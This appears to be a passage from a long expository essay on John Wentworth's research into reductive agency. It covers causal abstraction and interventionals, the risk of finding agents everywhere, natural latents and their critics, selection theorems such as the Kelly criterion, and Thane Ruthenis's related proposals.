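Only the last row matches, so ω has to pair one high-level intervention with changes to both the payout and the memory. We can't avoid this when the payout stays at $1.50. In an ordinary model, fixing the payout at its existing value changes nothing else, so the stake can fall only if something besides the payout changes.

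We can therefore get a strange loop from ordinary parts, but the high-level model can't describe an investor with false beliefs, so it has no place for the second and third rows. Whether it still counts as an abstraction depends on the definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, allow translations that cover only some low-level states, and consider interventions only on whole groups of variables. If we put K and the actual terms of the investment in one group, and translate them only when they match, the model counts as an abstraction. Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction must also cover the states where they don't match. If staking nothing is free, an investor who knows the terms would never stake $1 to get $1 back, but one with a false belief might, so the model doesn't meet this definition.

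The investor example is also consistent with the result by Jørgensen and colleagues on when agents can't emerge at a higher level. Their result allows several exceptions, including when the high-level model discards something the agent can observe. The high-level model does this here by merging the investor's memory with the terms.

### Changing rules instead of values

K might seem necessary only because do() is so limited that it can fix the payout but can't make the investor respond. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extends Beckers and Halpern's definitions to interventions that replace a variable's rule with another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues go further with "interventionals", which take the existing rules and return new ones. For example, an interventional can reverse whatever rule a variable follows.

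An interventional on all the variables can turn any model into any other with the same variables, so it can express any single model-changing query, such as "make the payout $1 whatever the stake, and make the stake whatever is best under that rule".

The difficulty comes from combining these queries. Ordinary interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable replaces the first. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call a set of operations that behaves like this an intervention algebra. Many interventionals don't qualify. For example, reversing a rule twice restores the original rule instead of leaving it reversed.

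The investor's queries don't qualify either if the stake and the payout are the only variables. Suppose someone announces that the payout is now $1 whatever the stake. The investor chooses to stake nothing, so the new model has a stake of $0 and a payout of $1. If someone forces the stake to $0 before the announcement, the resulting model is the same. Now suppose the original terms return. The stake should go back to $1 if the investor had chosen to stake nothing, but it should stay at $0 if someone had forced it. No operation can do both, because it starts from the same model in each case.

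Adding K solves this because the model then shows whether the stake still depends on the investor's memory. Making the terms a variable that the stake depends on would also work, as Kenton and colleagues do with their mechanism variables. Interventionals can therefore express model-changing queries one at a time, but the queries combine properly only if the model has a variable for whatever the investor consults.

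### Finding agents everywhere

If we can choose ω freely, we can find agents where there are none. For example, a standing order at a bank might always pay $1 into the investment. If ω translates "fix the payout at $1" into "fix the payout at $1 and cancel the transfer", and translates other terms similarly, the standing order gives all the same answers as the investor, but only because whoever wrote the translation worked out the best stake. Forbidding ω to change the stake directly doesn't help much, because the bank's computer stores the amount to transfer, and we could call that number a belief and change it instead.

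Philosophers know this problem from debates about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions make the question trivial, because almost any object runs almost any program under some mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for neural networks and causal abstraction. If a network solves a task and meets some technical conditions, such as retaining all the information about its input at every layer, then its internal states can be recoded to match any algorithm for that task that could fit in the network.

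They also tested this by training flexible recodings. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They replaced part of a language model's internal state with the state from another sentence, and checked whether its answer changed as the algorithm predicted. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a simpler task, though, even their flexible recodings matched one algorithm only about half the time.

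Deriving ω from τ isn't enough to prevent this, because the recoding happens before τ applies. One response is to allow only simple recodings, such as rotations. Geiger and others trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both don't. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. They couldn't find this algorithm in separate groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the space of the neurons' values. However, a simple recoding will miss anything that the network stores in a more complicated way, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a recoding's simplicity against its accuracy.

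Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a system can run an algorithm in a minimal sense even if it takes a complicated recoding to match the two. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair first, we should expect the same method to work with arrows.

This distinguishes the investor from the standing order. Suppose the new terms pay nothing for no stake and 50 cents for $1. For the investor, we copy those two numbers into K and the comparison produces a stake of 0, whereas for the standing order we have to work out the best stake ourselves and enter it. The same simple translation works for the investor under any straight-line terms, and the investor's own parts determine the stake.

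We would still have to find K inside a real system. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree about interventions without showing where each high-level variable is in the low-level model. Constructive abstraction does show this, because it assigns each high-level variable a fixed group of low-level variables. In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, his review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, Wentworth doubted that fixed groups could handle a fluid, because the particles at any given place keep changing. He later found that the fluid isn't even a τ-abstraction of its particles, and concluded that the definition applied to fewer cases than he had thought. Similarly, a bacterium keeps replacing its molecules, so no fixed list of them could be its memory of how much sugar there was a moment ago.

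## What became of the idea in Wentworth's later work?

Wentworth returned to clouds within weeks. In *Trace* (2020), he explained the design of a Python library he was building for his research that February. He wanted the library to handle programs that write and run other programs, and algorithms that make decisions based on the structure of another computation. He called these abilities "the 'clouds' needed to formulate reductive agents".

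### Models as data

Trace stores a computation as a "context", which is a list of names with a value or rule for each. For example, a context might set x to 1, y to 2 and z to x + y, so z is 3. Changing y to 3 produces a new context where z is 4 and leaves the old one unchanged. This change is a do() intervention, and Trace uses one for every function call. In the factorial program, each call is a copy of the same context with a smaller n.

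Wentworth didn't write out an agent in this notation, but the investor is easy to express in it. If the terms of the investment are a context, the investor can copy it once with a stake of $0 and once with a stake of $1, then choose the stake with the higher profit. The model inside the cloud is now ordinary data, and the investor consults it by calling a function.

A program can have a cloud without being an agent, though. Wentworth realised that programs need this flexible structure whenever they reach an "if" statement, because the condition determines which other values matter, and almost every program has an "if" statement. Trace also starts from a computation that somebody has already written down. Wentworth planned to use it for algorithms that turn a detailed computation into a simpler one, and those algorithms would have to find an investor among the molecules.

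### Where an agent ends

Later in 2020, Wentworth asked where an agent stops and its environment begins. He thought this boundary exists only in a zoomed-out description, as he had said of agents in January. He didn't mention clouds this time, so the link to reductive agency is an inference, though an easy one.

By then he defined abstraction by what information about one part of the world reaches distant parts. He had earlier defined it by whether interventions on two models match. For example, the plasma in a star moves in complicated ways, but someone predicting the star's effect on another star needs only its total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre of mass, because noise in between wipes out the rest of the information.

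Wentworth's main example is a laptop running a short program that sets x to 12 and prints 5x + 3. The user sees 63 on the screen but can't see the voltages in the transistors. The laptop's output is the information about it that reaches the rest of the world, and its input is the information about the rest of the world that reaches it. If the fan gets louder during a long calculation, the user learns something that isn't in the program's specification, which programmers call a leaky abstraction.

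If the laptop runs an AI agent instead, the outputs are the agent's actions and the inputs are its observations. An observation here is a fact about the environment, not the signal that reaches the agent. For a driver in fog, it might be the position of the car ahead, while the light reaching the driver's eyes gives only noisy information about that position. An agent may therefore not know its own inputs. Wentworth accepted this because there is no sharp point where a signal enters a person. Choosing the eye, the photoreceptors or the optic nerve would hardly change the high-level model, because all three carry much the same information about distant things.

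This lets an agent be wrong about at least its immediate situation, whereas the original cloud couldn't represent an investor with false beliefs.

However, a system can have this kind of boundary without containing a strange loop. A star has such a boundary, but it doesn't choose its momentum. Wentworth identifies an agent only by assuming that the program in the laptop is one. The new definition also leaves out interventions, which were the only way to distinguish the investor from a system that always stakes $1.

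Wentworth later added the condition on goals that agents optimise things far from their own actions. Someone who organises a party, for instance, affects it through a long series of intermediate events. The condition excludes the trick of giving the two-button device a point for whatever it does. A commenter felt that it assumed away one of the main difficulties in deciding what has goals.

### Where the high-level variables come from

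Experiments can identify agents once someone has chosen the variables, but different variables can yield different agents. Wentworth hoped the structure of the world would determine which variables to use. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds converge on roughly the same high-level summaries of the world. When he appeared on the podcast AXRP in 2022, it described his research plan as understanding agency through natural abstractions.

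Wentworth began with information at a distance. Suppose people pass a "yes" or "no" down a line, and each person mishears it 10% of the time. The tenth person has the right answer about 55% of the time, and the fiftieth does almost no better than guessing. But if nobody mistakes the language of the message, the fiftieth person still knows whether it was in English or French. His telephone theorem generalises this. Along any such chain, information about the start can only shrink or stay the same, so it eventually levels off. Any information that remains must be carried by some quantity that, in the limit, passes along unchanged.

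He then looked for information that is available in many places at once. You can work out how fast a gear is rotating from any small patch of it, but one atom's thermal motion tells you almost nothing about an atom on the other side. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell developed this into the idea of a natural latent, a variable that meets two conditions:

- once you know it, the parts of the system tell you nothing more about each other;
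- you can still work it out if any one part is missing.

We can see why different minds would agree on such a variable by simplifying the gear to two patches, each of which reveals the speed exactly. Suppose another mind makes the same predictions about the patches but explains the connection between them with its own variable. Given that variable, the two patches are independent, so the speeds we read from them are independent too. But the two readings are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so the other mind's variable must determine the speed, whatever else it includes.

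Natural latents could help with the investor example, although Wentworth didn't apply them there. The high-level model of an investor made of ordinary parts had to merge the investor's memory with the actual terms of the investment. If the contract, the broker's computer and the investor's memory all contain the same terms, then "the terms" are a natural latent, which is a reason to merge the copies. But this doesn't tell us which copy determines the stake, and we need to know that to find the agent. If the investor misremembers the terms, the copies no longer agree and "the terms" are no longer a natural latent.

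### Objections to the natural abstractions work

In 2023, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan wrote the most thorough critique. They proved some of Wentworth's theorems in full for the first time and argued that the theorems gave little support to his main claims.

One of their objections is again about choosing variables, because the choice can determine whether information is redundant. Suppose two particles are 1 cm apart, and the point midway between them is either 5 cm to the left or 5 cm to the right of a mark. You can work out which side both particles are on from the position of either one, so this information is redundant. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by its midpoint and the displacement between them. If the order of the particles is random, knowing one of those numbers doesn't help you predict the other, so the information is no longer redundant.

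Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred way to divide up the world, because causes act locally. He argued that it therefore makes little sense to mix variables from five distant patches of space. The critics weren't convinced, because it seems reasonable to describe a large collection of particles by its centre of mass, which mixes the positions of all of them. Their example shows that locality has to rule out some descriptions that physicists use, but it doesn't refute Wentworth's reply.

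They also argued that two minds can have the same information in forms that neither can translate. An encrypted file, for example, contains everything in the original but doesn't help someone without the key. Wentworth agreed, and had already been working on this problem. He also agreed that theorems about infinite distances don't explain everyday abstractions. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theorem about information that survives over infinite distances leaves it out.

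Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shared Wentworth's hopes for natural abstractions, made the point about infinity more sharply. After questioning Wentworth at length about a theorem on redundant information, he found that it worked only with infinitely many variables. The world contains finitely many windows, so the theorem couldn't explain the concept of a window. Another theorem was supposed to show that natural summaries have a convenient mathematical form. Soares objected that it assumes a small summary exists, which is what needs explaining. Wentworth conceded that this was "a great big gap".

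Soares also disputed one of Wentworth's reasons for thinking that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, followed by one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Wentworth had argued that a market of the two would reject both deals, because one of them would object each time, even though accepting both would leave each of them $2 better off. Soares answered that clever traders would accept both deals and settle up between themselves, and by his account Wentworth seemed to change his mind.

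Soares still liked Wentworth's intuitions and was glad that he was pursuing the subject, but complained that he claimed more for the mathematics than it could support. Wentworth responded that they had talked when his confidence in the results was at a peak, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend them to finite cases. He doubted that this explained the whole disagreement.

### Which agents survive selection?

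In 2021 Wentworth also tried to understand agents by studying the processes that produce them. A selection theorem is a result about the kind of agent that evolution, training or market competition will favour. *Selection Theorems* (2021) sets out what he wanted to learn about such agents: what their components are, how the components connect to each other and the world, and how this abstract structure relates to the low-level system that implements it. He calls the last of these "embedding", and it is very close to the reductive agency problem.

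He made the connection explicit a few days later in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). He took (A → B) → A as the right basic form for an agent and drew it with a cloud. Low-level physics has no built-in clouds or strange loops, he observed, but he expected some chunks of the world to abstract into models of this form. A model with a cloud would then summarise almost all the information about the chunk that reaches distant places. This conjecture combines the cloud from January 2020 with his later definition of abstraction, and the post gives no example.

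Wentworth lists the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, among the existing selection theorems. Suppose gamblers bet repeatedly on a coin that comes up in their favour 60% of the time, and a win doubles the stake. If they stake 20% of their money each time, their wealth grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. Those who stake half lose about 3% per bet, and those who stake everything go broke at their first loss. After enough bets, the gamblers who stake 20% own nearly all the money. They act as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, but they don't need a model to do so, since a machine that always stakes 20% would do just as well.

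Selection favours something more like an agent when conditions vary. Suppose the chance of winning changes from bet to bet, and gamblers learn it just before betting. With a 90% chance, they do best to stake 80% of their money, which gives long-run growth of about 44% per bet, compared with 15% for someone who sticks to 20%. Wentworth took the general argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which is that a choice made on the spot can use local information, while one that selection fixes in advance has to work in every environment. His own Gooder Regulator theorem captures part of this, but he thought it relied on a rather artificial limit on how much information the system could keep.

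Even the second group of gamblers could use a simple formula, doubling the chance of winning and subtracting one. To get (A → B) → A, we would have to show that selection produces systems that consult a model, not only systems that behave as if they did. Wentworth considered the internal structure of evolved agents the most interesting open problem in the programme. He expected large agents that evolved in complex enough environments to have separate parts for things like goals and world models.

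Some evidence from biology supports Wentworth. Researchers can swap receptor circuits in bacteria to make them follow different chemicals, which would be hard if everything in the cell depended on everything else. In simulations, modular systems also evolve when the goals vary in a modular way. One of Wentworth's explanations for this is that modules make most mutations less harmful. A reader questioned that explanation and thought modules exist so that small mutations can have large effects, such as adding a whole body segment.

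One of Wentworth's mathematical arguments for modularity seems to support the opposite conclusion. Natural selection is more likely to find a good design if many similar designs are nearly as good, which he calls a broad peak. He argues that peaks are broadest when parameters interact little. But suppose the loss from changing two parameters by x and y is x² + y² + 2kxy, where k measures how strongly they interact. The area in which the loss stays below a given level is proportional to 1/√(1 − k²), so it is smallest with no interaction and two-thirds larger when k is 0.8. Interaction also shrinks the determinant that Wentworth uses to measure width, and a smaller determinant means a broader peak. His other arguments for modularity don't depend on this calculation.

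In the comments on *Selection Theorems*, Charlie Steiner asked why we couldn't model people however suits us, sometimes with probabilities and sometimes with true-or-false beliefs. Wentworth replied that a system may not fit the form we choose. For example, if a forecast has two separate peaks, summarising it with a single best estimate will mislead us. This is a good reason to reject some descriptions, but several others might still fit equally well.

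A reviewer writing as DragonGod admired the programme but doubted that "agent" was the right target. Large language models that have only been pretrained are powerful but don't behave like agents in the usual sense, so theorems about agents might not apply to the systems that matter most. DragonGod proposed studying everything that optimisation produces. That would suit a general theory of AI systems, but it would not answer Wentworth's question of what distinguishes an agent. Wentworth told another commenter that he wanted to know the sense in which *E. coli* approximates an ideal rational agent "and a rock doesn't".

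About two years after the post, Thomas Kwa commented that he hadn't seen much research on selection theorems since, and suggested that the problem might be too hard for the field at that stage. Some progress has come from outside Wentworth's programme. The theorem in *General agents need world models* resembles Richens and Everitt's result, but it concerns agents that perform well across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, and its proof recovers a predictive model of the environment from the agent's choices. Because the proof uses only those choices, the theorem would apply even to an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment.

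### Agents that build abstractions

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, tried to bring these ideas together in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, which he labels speculative. Wentworth had asked how an agent could appear in someone's high-level description of a system. Ruthenis considers why a system that builds high-level descriptions might become an agent.

Simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, so a system modelling a large environment saves effort by describing it at several levels. The objects at each level behave differently and need different strategies. In the discussion, Ruthenis explained that an optimiser also has to translate its goals between levels. If it starts with a goal about a bundle of atoms and then builds a model of the solar system in which the bundle is a single dot, it has to recognise that its goal is now about the dot. A system that can do this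 for any new model has something close to a general ability to pursue goals. The argument gives a reason for agency to develop, but it starts with a system that already optimises, so it doesn't explain how an optimiser arises from parts that don't optimise.

At the end of 2023, Ruthenis proposed that an ideal agent is like a mirror for causes. When you read a news article, you work backwards from the page to the events behind it, much as you plan by working backwards from the result you want to the actions that would bring it about. If these are versions of the same process, mathematics developed for one might carry over to the other. Planning resembles Wentworth's strange loop because the model of later events determines the earlier action.

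A perfect mirror would have to be at least as big as the universe, and would run into paradoxes when it tried to model itself. Ruthenis proposed that real agents are approximate mirrors, and looked to natural abstractions for a theory of the approximation. He was unsure whether this picture was a real insight or just a helpful way of thinking, but he hoped for solid intermediate results by the end of 2025 and a robust solution to alignment by 2030. In a later post, *Research Agenda*, he wrote that he was fairly satisfied with his progress. By then he was working on how to build standalone models of the world, and was offering bounties to people who found flaws in the plan.

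### After the clouds

The October 2021 post may be the last in which Wentworth used clouds and strange loops. His more recent technical work is mainly about natural latents. In May 2025, he offered a bounty for settling whether an approximately deterministic "maximal redund" always exists. A redund is a variable that you can work out from each of several parts of a system, and a maximal one includes all the others. If you can read every redund exactly, you can combine them into one big redund, but if your readings are approximate, the errors may add up as you combine more redunds.

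*Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time. It lists Wentworth and Lorell's paper on natural latents and a paper by Garrabrant and others on causality between levels of abstraction. The second paper is closer to the question of January 2020. Agency is still the larger goal. When someone asked how the natural abstractions work would lead to safer AI, the reply was that the plan was to work out the core of the theory of agency first, and that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models was probably confused.
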